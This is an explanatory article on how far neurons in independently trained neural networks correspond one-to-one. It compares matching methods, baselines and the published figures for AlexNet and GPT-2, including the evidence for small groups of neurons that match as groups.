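# Partial one-to-one neuron correspondence between independently trained neural networks

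## What counts as a match between neurons in two networks?

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. A random seed determines the starting weights, and often the order of the training examples, so two networks with the same design and data but different seeds go through training differently. They usually end up performing about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starts, and each labelled between 58.65% and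 58.84% of the validation photographs correctly.

Researchers have found that when two networks are trained independently and perform equally well, some neurons in one have a near-identical partner in the other, while others have no partner that present methods can find. This is called partial one-to-one neuron correspondence. The measured share of matching neurons depends heavily on what counts as a partner.

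### Why position says nothing

In these comparisons, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output after the nonlinearity. Researchers run the network on a fixed list of inputs and record that coordinate for each one, which gives the neuron's activation vector. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position of an image, so researchers treat all the outputs of one filter (a channel) as a single neuron, with one entry for each image and position. In language models, the vector has one entry per token, which is a word or piece of a word.

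Matching neurons by their position in a layer fails because a layer's neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that take a single number x and compute h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(4 − x), and the network's output is 3h₁ + 5h₂. At x = 1 the neurons give 1 and 3, so the output is 18. Now swap the neurons, so that h₁ = ReLU(4 − x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), and swap their outgoing weights, so that the output is 5h₁ + 3h₂. The output is still 18 at x = 1, and it is unchanged at every other x, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum.

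The same holds for any layer. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) writes the reordering as a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If PW and Pb replace a layer's weights W and biases b, and VPᵀ replaces the next layer's weights V, the network computes exactly the same function. The paper credits this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Only the random seed determines which ordering a training run ends in. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 5 in one network to match neuron 5 in the other, so any comparison has to search for matches.

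### Semi-matching and matching

The search needs a measure of similarity, and nearly all the studies use Pearson correlation. For neuron i in network A and neuron j in network B it is

r = average over inputs of (aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ),

where μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The value is 1 when the two activation vectors rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one mirrors the other. Rescaling a neuron leaves r unchanged. That is convenient, since a ReLU network can double one neuron's output and halve its outgoing weights without any effect on the function. Correlation could in principle miss nonlinear kinds of dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated their alignment with mutual information, which measures how far knowing one neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the other's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first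 layer stayed the same.

Suppose now that two layers of three neurons give these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A semi-matching pairs each neuron in network A with the most similar neuron in network B, and several A neurons may share a partner. In this example, it pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.4 and an average of 0.8. A matching gives every A neuron a different B neuron and maximises the total similarity. Here that gives A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.9 and an average of 0.63. A2's similarity to its partner is then only 0.3, although its similarity to B1 is 0.8. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would lower the total to 1.7.

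Is A2 matched or not? It depends on the question. The semi-matching shows that A2 has a lookalike; the matching shows that layer B is not a reordered copy of layer A. Li and colleagues suggested how such leftovers might arise: one network may use six filters to cover what another covers with five, so that the sixth has to pair with something almost unrelated. (Whether small groups of neurons then correspond as groups is a separate matter.)

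However, semi-matching depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from the B side of the table gives a total of 1.9, because B2's best match is A2. Semi-matching also gives large layers inflated scores. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) constructs two layers with no similarity to each other, and a third, twice as large, that contains copies of the neurons of both. Semi-matching rates each small layer as perfectly similar to the large one, which could wrongly suggest that the small layers resemble each other. The paper's own score gives every neuron in a layer equal weight and lets each neuron divide its weight among several partners. It rates each small layer's similarity to the large one at 0.5, and for layers of equal size it reduces to ordinary matching.

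Two layers of n neurons can be paired in n! ways, too many for any computer to try at realistic widths. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing in a time that grows only as a power of n. Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but that algorithm maximises the number of pairs in an unweighted graph, whereas maximising a sum of correlations requires a weighted one. The average similarity under the best matching is the permutation correlation of the layer. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use a score of this kind to measure how close two networks come to being reorderings of each other.

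A stricter rule discards doubtful pairs, even if that leaves some neurons unmatched. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, and calls the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons. In the table, this rule keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and leaves A2 unmatched.

### What a one-to-one comparison cannot see

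A permutation reorders neurons without mixing them. A rotation replaces each neuron with a weighted mixture of neurons while preserving all lengths and angles among the activation patterns. A general linear map allows any weighted mixture, including those that change lengths and angles. Each family contains the one before it (if "rotation" includes reflections), so a comparison that allows a broader family finds at least as much similarity. Popular measures such as centred kernel alignment are unaffected by rotations, so they rate a layer and its rotated copy as identical.

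The gap between these families can be large. Take two independent features, meaning properties of the input such as a vertical edge or a patch of red, with equal variance and each measured from its average. Network A gives each feature its own neuron: A1 = f₁ and A2 = f₂. Network B holds the same features turned by 45 degrees:

B1 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and B2 = (f₂ − f₁)/√2.

Each neuron in A now has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each neuron in B, and reordering the neurons cannot improve the match. B still contains both features, because (B1 − B2)/√2 equals f₁ and (B1 + B2)/√2 equals f₂. In general, if one network has a separate neuron for each of n such features and the other spreads them evenly over n neurons, each pair of neurons across the networks has a correlation of magnitude 1/√n. This is because each feature supplies 1/n of a mixed neuron's variance, and the magnitude of the correlation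 is the square root of that share. The magnitude is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred, but a linear map recovers all the features in both cases.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, derive this deflation for matching scores, and add a case in which both networks mix. If one groups its features as (1,2), (3,4) and the other as (2,3), (4,5), the best partners share only one feature out of two. With equal weights they correlate at 0.5. Dravid and colleagues give a formula that covers both situations. Let s be the variance that a neuron owes to the shared feature, divided by the variance it owes to everything else. If the leftovers in the two networks are unrelated, then

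r = 1/√((1 + 1/s_A)(1 + 1/s_B)).

Two neurons with s = 1 correlate at 0.5, and s must be 9 in both for the correlation to reach 0.9. A correlation near 1 is therefore strong evidence that the same thing dominates both neurons. A middling correlation is ambiguous. A value of 0.5 could come from a pure neuron paired with a four-way mixture, from two neurons that are each half shared signal and half something else, or from some other combination.

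### Why the neuron axes matter at all

In a network without nonlinearities, it would make little sense to insist on matching single neurons when a linear map can recover everything. Brown and colleagues point out that applying any rotation to the first layer of such a network and the inverse rotation in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Its neurons are therefore one arbitrary set of axes among infinitely many.

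ReLU removes that freedom. Suppose the weighted sums in a two-neuron layer are (1, −1), so ReLU outputs (1, 0). If the sums are swapped first, ReLU outputs (0, 1), which the next layer can swap back. If they are instead rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, they become (0, −1.41) and ReLU outputs (0, 0). An input with sums (2, −2) would also give (0, 0) after the rotation, though the original layer gave (2, 0) for it, so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

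In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, the only invertible linear maps that can be moved from one side of ReLU to the other are permutations combined with positive rescalings of single neurons. They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing it and all earlier layers, and retraining the rest. Random permutations with rescaling reduced the network's accuracy much less than random rotations did.

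The neuron axes therefore form what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, this applies to the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers, where the nonlinearity acts. It does not apply to the residual stream, the running vector that the layers read from and add to, which is a good reason to compare language models at their MLP neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a way to test whether activations actually gather around the axes.

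On this account, features lie off the axes because of superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a linear code y = Az in which the vector y of neuron outputs has fewer entries than the vector z of features. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but this does little harm if features seldom occur together.

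Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is a harder case than the 45-degree turn. There, the number of neurons equaled the number of features, so a linear map could undo the mixing. In superposition no linear map can do so in general, although nonlinear methods can still recover the features if few enough are active at once. Even permissive linear measures can then be misleading. Liu and colleagues calculate that if two networks represent the same n features in m neurons through unrelated random mixtures, two standard similarity scores fall to about m/n when m is much smaller than n. With ten features per neuron, networks with identical features would score roughly 0.1. Real networks trained alike may well mix their features in related ways, so their scores are probably higher. Still, failing to find a match for a neuron is weak evidence that the other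 network lacks a feature.

### How much similarity comes for free

The opposite error is to count a chance correlation as a match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for each neuron's best match among the 98,304 neurons of another model. If all of these candidates were unrelated to the neuron and activations followed a bell curve, the best candidate would still correlate with it at about 0.4 over 100 inputs and about 0.14 over 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, which reduces the best chance correlation to below 0.001.

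More data does not remove every misleading correlation, however. Two neurons that both respond to the brightness of an image, or to the start of a text, will correlate however many inputs are used, but that alone does not make them the same neuron. Studies therefore need a baseline, and they use several kinds that rule out different explanations for a correlation.

One precaution is to run the same comparison on untrained networks. If they match as well as trained ones, the similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs rather than from training. Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. Dravid and colleagues, however, found very few mutual nearest neighbours between untrained networks. The two studies used different models, but they also used different measures, which may explain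 much of the contrast. Permutation correlation averages over every neuron in a layer, so broad, unspecific responses can raise it, while the count of mutual nearest neighbours depends on specific pairs.

Another baseline keeps the trained network but randomly rotates each layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues do this approximately, by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, and then look for each neuron's best partner among the resulting mixtures of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with real neurons minus its best correlation with mixtures, averaged over the other models. A neuron whose best correlation is 0.8 with a real neuron and 0.2 with a mixture has an excess of 0.6. If the mixtures match as well as the real neurons, the two networks may share information, but not neuron by neuron. Rotation is therefore the most direct check on a claim about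 single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal when its excess is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same cut-off to each pair of models separately.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one layer from its own axes towards random ones. Between image classifiers trained from different seeds, similarity fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, similarity would have stayed the same.

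The remaining kind of baseline shuffles the inputs for one network, so that the correlation compares the two networks' responses to different inputs. Each neuron keeps the same overall distribution of values, so any matches that remain must come from those distributions or from the search procedure. Dravid and colleagues were left with roughly 20 to 100 matches, in models with tens of thousands of neurons or more. A full shuffle is too lenient for time series, because neighbouring moments resemble each other and a slow drift in two series can look like agreement. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which compares features of multimodal models on episodes of the television series *Friends*, therefore shifts one model's whole record by a fixed offset and solves the matching again for each of 12,044 offsets.

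Shuffling is also the easiest baseline to beat. Two untrained networks could beat it on average correlation because both still respond to the same pictures. A result that beats only this baseline is therefore little evidence of what training did.

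## How many neurons have a single partner in another network?

Published figures range from about 1% of the neurons in a language model to 83% of the neurons in one layer of an image classifier. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the networks, but much of it comes from which neurons the researchers searched, what baseline they subtracted, what threshold they set for a match, and whether they let two neurons share a partner.

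### Four copies of an image classifier

Li and colleagues carried out the founding experiment in 2015 with four copies of AlexNet, an image-recognition network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. In the original AlexNet, some layers received input from only half of the previous layer because the designers had to split the network across two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping of neurons would have to arise from training. They trained the four copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

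They then ran the contest's 50,000 validation photographs through the networks. A conv1 channel produces a 55 × 55 grid of values for each photograph, so its activation vector has about 151 million entries. Chance agreement is negligible in samples that large. For the main count, they took two of the four copies, Net1 and Net2, and correlated every channel in Net1 with every channel in the same layer of Net2. The table gives the share of Net1 channels that had no match above 0.5 and the number that did.

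| Layer | Channels | No match above 0.5 | Channels with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | about 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | about 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | about 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | about 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

The five layers together have 1,376 channels, of which roughly 480, or 35%, have a match. The 83% match rate in conv1 covers only about 80 filters, because conv1 is the smallest layer. The threshold for a match is also modest, since at a correlation of 0.5, one channel's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

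Within conv1, the best correlations fall from near 1 for the best-matched channel to about 0.3 for the worst. By a rough calculation, if the 96 channels of Net2 were independent and equally variable, a random mixture of them would correlate at about 0.25 with the channel it most resembled. The worst-matched channels in Net1 correlate only slightly better than such a mixture would. Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that activated each channel most strongly. In each of the first three layers, the eight best pairs were near-perfect counterparts, while the eight worst showed features that no single channel in the other network had learned.

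Those figures describe each channel's best match. When Li and colleagues required every channel to have a different partner, most channels kept the same one, especially those with high correlations. Where the partner changed, the new one was often a much worse match. This would be expected if the networks sometimes use different numbers of filters for the same job. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that in the first two layers, a few channels together could often predict a channel in the other network.

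It is not entirely clear whether the percentages in the table come from one-to-one matching or from a rule that lets several neurons share a partner. Li and colleagues write that 17% of conv1 neurons "have no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5", which most naturally means that no candidate exceeded 0.5. But they introduce the figure as a limit on one-to-one matching, and the plot they cite shows both rules. On the natural reading, 83% of conv1 neurons have a good counterpart, but fewer could have one that no other neuron shares.

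The choice of correlation as the measure seems to matter less. When Li and colleagues used mutual information instead, the best pairs hardly changed, and they judged the worst-matched channels to be similar too. To estimate mutual information, they drew 60,000 random activation samples and sorted each channel's values into bins that held 5% of them each, with a separate bin for values at or near zero, which ReLU produces in large numbers. They then counted how often each combination of bins occurred. A bigger limitation is that the percentages come from only one of the six possible pairs among the four networks.

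### Five copies of GPT-2

Language models allow a much larger search. Gurnee and colleagues used GPT-2 models in two sizes, each of which Stanford researchers had retrained from five random seeds. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons (36,864 in all), and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 (98,304 in all). Gurnee's team repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, which belongs to another model family and has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

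The inputs were the 100 million tokens mentioned earlier, which came from the Pile, a public collection of text. Gurnee and colleagues cut the text into stretches of 512 tokens and left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. Comparing two medium-sized models means computing 98,304², or about 9.7 billion, correlations. The activations themselves would take up far too much storage, but a correlation does not require them all at once. For two neurons with activations x and y over n tokens,

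r = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n·x̄²) · √(Σy² − n·ȳ²)),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is enough to keep running totals of x, y, x², y² and xy, and to discard each batch of activations after adding it in.

From these correlations they computed the excess correlation of each neuron i in the first model:

excess(i) = average over m of [ max over j of r(i, j) − max over k of r(i, k) ].

Here m runs over the four other models, j over every neuron in model m, and k over random mixtures of the neurons in each of its layers.

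In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%, although the paper's text gives 1.23%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M (about 460 neurons) and 4.16% in GPT-2 small (about 1,530). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share of universal ones.

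These conditions should make matches easier to find. Gurnee and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and training data because they assumed that a new random seed is the smallest possible change. They expected the result to give a rough bound on how many neurons would match between models that differ in more ways.

A neuron with a good partner in one model usually had one in the others too. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues took its best correlation in each of the four other models and subtracted the lowest of these from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The average over all neurons is weaker evidence, because a neuron with no good partner anywhere also has a small difference. The average over universal neurons means that their best partners in the four models are usually about equally good, so whether a neuron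 has a partner depends largely on the neuron, not on which two networks are compared.

### Moving the pass mark

A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, shows how much the answer depends on the 0.5 threshold. It compared one GPT-2 small model with each of four others from the same Stanford series on 5 million tokens, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training). The table shows the percentage of neurons above each threshold, averaged over the comparisons.

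| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps these shares amount to about 4,180, 2,100 and 890 neurons. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 doubles the count, and raising it by 0.1 cuts it by more than half. A figure such as "about 5% of GPT-2's neurons are universal" therefore depends heavily on the threshold. There is no sign of a gap between 0.4 and 0.6 separating matched neurons from unmatched ones, because the count would hardly change as the threshold moved through such a gap.

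Training time has a much smaller effect. At the first checkpoint, the share of neurons above 0.5 was already five sixths of its value at the last checkpoint, and most of the remaining rise came before step 200,000. More than 80% of the neurons that passed the threshold at one checkpoint still passed it at the next.

The 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small with the same threshold and the same kind of baseline. One likely reason is that Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess over the four other models before applying the threshold, while *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applies the threshold to each comparison and then averages the percentages. Suppose a neuron has an excess of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the four models. Its average of 0.475 is below the threshold, so Gurnee and colleagues would not count it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* would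 count it in two of the four comparisons, which adds half a neuron to the average count.

The effect can also go the other way. A neuron with values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.45 averages 0.6, so it counts fully under the first procedure but only half under the second. The net effect depends on how many neurons lie on either side of the threshold. In the table, 5.62% of neurons had an excess between 0.4 and 0.5 at the last checkpoint, and 3.30% had one between 0.5 and 0.6. With more neurons just below the threshold than just above it, judging each comparison separately should raise the total, which matches the direction of the observed difference. The order of the steps may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies also used different amounts of text and one of them used models that had not finished training. Chance correlations do not explain the difference, since 5 million tokens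 are enough to keep them below about 0.01.

### Why 83% and 1% are not on one scale

The studies measured different quantities, so we can't conclude from the 83% in conv1 and the 1.27% in GPT-2 medium that image models converge and language models do not.

| Study | Networks compared | Candidates for each neuron | Condition for a match | Can two neurons share a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one AlexNet with one other, different seeds | the 96 to 384 channels of the same layer | correlation above 0.5 | yes, on the natural reading |
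| Gurnee and colleagues | one GPT-2 or Pythia model with four others, different seeds | every neuron in the other model | excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over four models | yes |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | one GPT-2 small with each of four others, different seeds | every neuron in the other model | excess correlation above 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 in each comparison | yes |
| Dravid and colleagues | models from different families | every neuron in the other model | each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour | no |

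The largest known difference is that the AlexNet count used raw correlation and the GPT-2 count used excess correlation. A channel in AlexNet needed a correlation of 0.5 to count. A neuron in GPT-2 needed 0.5 more than the random mixtures achieved, so if they reached 0.2, it needed 0.7. If they reached 0.5, the neuron could not pass even with an exact match in all four models, because no correlation exceeds 1. This can happen when a neuron follows something that affects most of a layer at once, such as overall brightness. Excess correlation therefore excludes some genuine matches, which lowers the count. That may be acceptable in a study of the neuron axes, since a pattern that any random mixture picks up is poor evidence for them.

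This deduction also depends on the width of the layer. Suppose a neuron has an exact twin in the other network, and the twin's layer consists of n independent, equally variable neurons. A random mixture of those neurons then correlates with the original neuron at around 1/√n in magnitude, and the best of n such mixtures correlates a few times more strongly. The best mixture reaches about 0.25 for the 96 channels of conv1, but only about 0.06 for the 4,096 neurons of a layer in GPT-2 medium. Real neurons are not independent, which raises both figures. Under the GPT-2 criterion, a conv1 channel in AlexNet would need a raw correlation of roughly 0.75 or more, and the 83% would certainly shrink. Li and colleagues counted raw correlations without subtracting such a baseline, so the size of the drop can't be determined without the original activations.

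The number of candidates searched has the opposite effect. A conv1 channel had 96 candidates and a neuron in GPT-2 medium had 98,304, and adding candidates can raise the best correlation but not lower it. The GPT-2 studies were therefore more lenient in this respect, yet they still found few matches. The extra candidates probably helped only a little, though, because Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's closest counterpart is usually at a similar depth in the other model.

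Requiring a match on average over four models, instead of in one, should make only a modest difference. The four best correlations of a universal neuron typically differ by only about 0.1, so few neurons can qualify as universal because of a single unusually high correlation. The averaging matters mainly for neurons near the threshold, as the gap between 4.16% and 5.71% suggests.

The networks also differ in what their neurons take as input. The channels in conv1 take in the pixels of the photograph, which are identical for both copies. Every later layer takes its input from learned layers that already differ between the copies. This is true even of the first MLP neurons in GPT-2, because the model has already turned each token into a learned vector and passed it through an attention layer. These neurons may have more in common with the later layers of AlexNet than with conv1. The same lenient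 measure that gives 83% in conv1 gives only 8% in conv4. This tenfold drop is firmer evidence than any contrast between the image and language figures, because it occurs within one network and under one criterion.

### Counterparts and unique pairs

The seed-to-seed percentages for GPT-2 all come from semi-matching, so none is strictly a one-to-one count. For any two networks and any threshold, semi-matching can give more matches than there are separate pairs, but never fewer. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, it gives three matches above 0.5, although only two separate pairs exist.

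Near-duplicates of this kind are common in GPT-2 and are concentrated among the universal neurons. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons for the marker that opens a text. If another copy of the model had only 80, all 105 could still pass the test, but at least 25 would have no partner of their own.

How much this inflates the GPT-2 counts is unknown, because Gurnee and colleagues did not follow up with a one-to-one matching. They compared the weights of the apparent duplicates and found very few exact copies. They suggest that such neurons may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones, or that each may compute the same feature with its own errors, making the group more reliable than any single neuron. In either case, a one-to-one matching could still find a reasonably good match for many of them, so the inflation might be small.

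Even the usual matching can undercount the good pairs, because it maximises the sum of the correlations rather than the number of pairs above a threshold. Suppose A1 correlates at 0.95 with B1 and 0.52 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.51 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives the highest total, 1.25, but only one of those pairs is above 0.5. The other pairing totals 1.03, and both of its pairs are above 0.5. To find the largest possible number of separate pairs above a threshold, one can link neurons from the two networks wherever their correlation exceeds it, then find the largest set of links that do not share a neuron. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm mentioned earlier solves this problem.

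Dravid and colleagues enforce unique pairs by requiring two neurons to be each other's nearest neighbour. This rule can be looser or stricter than a correlation threshold. It has no minimum, so two neurons that correlate at 0.3 count as a pair if neither has a better match. But a neuron that correlates at 0.9 with its counterpart is left out if the counterpart correlates slightly better with a near-duplicate of that neuron. When they relaxed the rule to accept neurons that were among each other's k nearest, they found more pairs, though the partners are no longer unique when k is above 1.

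Dravid and colleagues also compare models from different families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, so their counts measure something different from the earlier ones. These models divide text into tokens differently, so their activation vectors do not line up. To align them, they keep only the token boundaries that both models share and average each neuron's activations between those boundaries. If one model splits a word after its second letter and the other splits it after its sixth, the whole word becomes a single entry. To find neurons that recur in three families, they match one model with each of the other two and keep only its neurons that have a partner in both. The models differ in design and training data as well as seed, so a match holds despite all three differences, but a missing match is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the seed alone.

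The GPT-2 results remain the standard reference for comparing neurons across seeds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which discusses several theories of why networks come to represent things alike, still relies on Gurnee and colleagues for neurons. The newer seed-to-seed work it cites compares the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned components, called latents, from a large set. As with neurons, only some of these latents recur across seeds under one-to-one matching. The neuron counts stop at models of about 400 million parameters partly because each additional seed requires training the whole model again.

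Toy models avoid that effort, and they show that few neurons can have a one-to-one match even when two networks have learned nearly the same things. Longon and colleagues generated data with 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and trained small networks to compress them into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds. The weights of such small networks show exactly which features each neuron carries, so they could compare how the neurons in each network divided up the features that both represented. Almost every neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network was below 0.5, although in the 32-neuron case both networks represented nearly all of the 64 features.

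These correlations are between weights, not activations, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for AlexNet or GPT-2. The networks also had too few neurons to give each feature its own, which forced them to mix features. The 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium suggest that real networks do not mix all of their features to the same degree.

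## When a neuron has no single partner, does a small group match a small group?

Small groups sometimes match, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for single partners. It comes mainly from the first two layers of AlexNet, and a stricter test on later image classifiers found very few matching small groups. In the earlier 45-degree example, no neuron in network A has a good partner in network B, but A1 and A2 together carry exactly the same information as B1 and B2 together. If real networks were like that, most neurons in a layer could lack a partner even though the layer divides into small groups that each match a group in the other network.

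Scores built from single pairs can't detect such blocks. Even Khosla and Williams's soft matching scores each pair separately, so it gives the two layers in the 45-degree example a score of only 0.71. A method that can combine neurons before comparing them would find a perfect match.

### Predicting a neuron from a few others

Li and colleagues therefore trained what they called a mapping layer between two of their AlexNet copies. It predicts each channel in Net2 as a weighted sum of all the channels in the same layer of Net1:

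b̂ⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ.

Training minimises the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼᵢ|, which grows with the absolute size of the weights. Each extra bit of weight adds the same penalty however small the weight already is, so a channel gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the error by less than the penalty it adds. With λ = 0 the map can use every channel. As λ rises, each prediction has to rely on fewer channels, and a perfect one-to-one correspondence would leave a single non-zero weight per channel.

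The table gives the average prediction error for several penalties.

| Layer | No penalty | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a penalty of 10⁻³ set most of the weights to zero but raised the error only from 0.170 to 0.172. Li and colleagues also tried a slightly heavier penalty, 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 channels per prediction and an error of 0.235. In conv2 they chose 10⁻³, which left 2.5 channels per prediction and an error of 0.392, against 0.372 without a penalty. They concluded that the first two layers mix local codes, in which a feature sits on a single neuron that other networks relearn, with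 slightly distributed codes, in which a feature is spread over a handful of neurons. If accurate prediction had required nearly all the channels, the code would have been fully distributed and the individual neurons would have been arbitrary axes.

An error of 0.392 is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a map that predicts zero everywhere. Li and colleagues scaled the channels so that the squared activations of a whole layer add up to about 1 for an average image. They used the software package Caffe, whose standard squared-error loss includes a factor of one half, as users discuss in the forum thread *Help to understand CPU implementation of euclidean loss layer* (2016). If they used that loss, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of about 0.5. The table supports this reading, because every layer's error levels off between 0.47 and 0.52 under the heaviest penalties, which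 remove nearly all the weights.

If 0.5 is taken as the point where no variance is explained, the unpenalised map explains about 66% of the variance in conv1 and the 4.7-channel map about 53%. In conv2 the figures are about 26% and 22%. A single partner with a correlation of 0.47 would explain as much in conv2 as the average group of 2.5 channels. A few conv2 channels therefore predict nearly as well as all of them, but both predictions are poor. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so the same few channels would predict somewhat better if their weights were refitted without it. The group sizes also depend on the researchers' choice of penalty, and the smaller groups in conv2 are not evidence that its code is more local than conv1's.

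From conv3 onwards the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues dropped those layers from the analysis. They could not tell whether the networks really differed there or training had failed to find a good map. The table suggests that training was at least part of the problem. Unpenalised training could have reached any map that penalised training found, so its error should have been no larger. But a penalty of 10⁻⁴ gave a smaller error than no penalty in all five layers, and in conv5 the unpenalised map (0.484) did worse than one with almost all its weights removed (0.477). Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with so many activations and so few weights. The 4,500 training iterations were probably too few.

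Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, attribute the failure to poor local minima. However, squared error plus an L1 penalty is a convex function of a linear map's weights, so it has no local minima worse than the global one, though training can still be slow. They start from the least-squares solution, which a standard formula gives directly, and they obtained usable maps at much greater depth. That starting point makes sense whether the problem is local minima or slow training. The small-group finding of 2015 rests on two layers, but the failure in the other three is not evidence against small groups there.

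### Sorting neurons into groups

A sparse map shows that one neuron depends on a few others, but a group-to-group match also requires those few to depend on an equally small group in return. To look for closed groups, Li and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to the conv1 mapping weights. They put the 96 channels of each network in one table of 192 rows and columns. Entries between the networks are the mapping weights, and entries between different channels of the same network are zero. The procedure joins the two channels with the largest weight into a cluster, then the next closest pair, and so on, comparing clusters by the average weight between their members. After 191 joins, all the channels are in one cluster, and the order of the joins forms a tree.

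Most of the smallest clusters in this tree contain one channel from each network, partly because the entry between two channels of the same network is set to zero, so they would hardly ever be joined directly. The larger clusters are more informative. Li and colleagues show two in which four channels from Net1 and four from Net2 predict one another, and they interpret each as a four-dimensional space that both networks span with different axes. They conclude more broadly that the networks share these low-dimensional spaces but not the individual neurons that span them.

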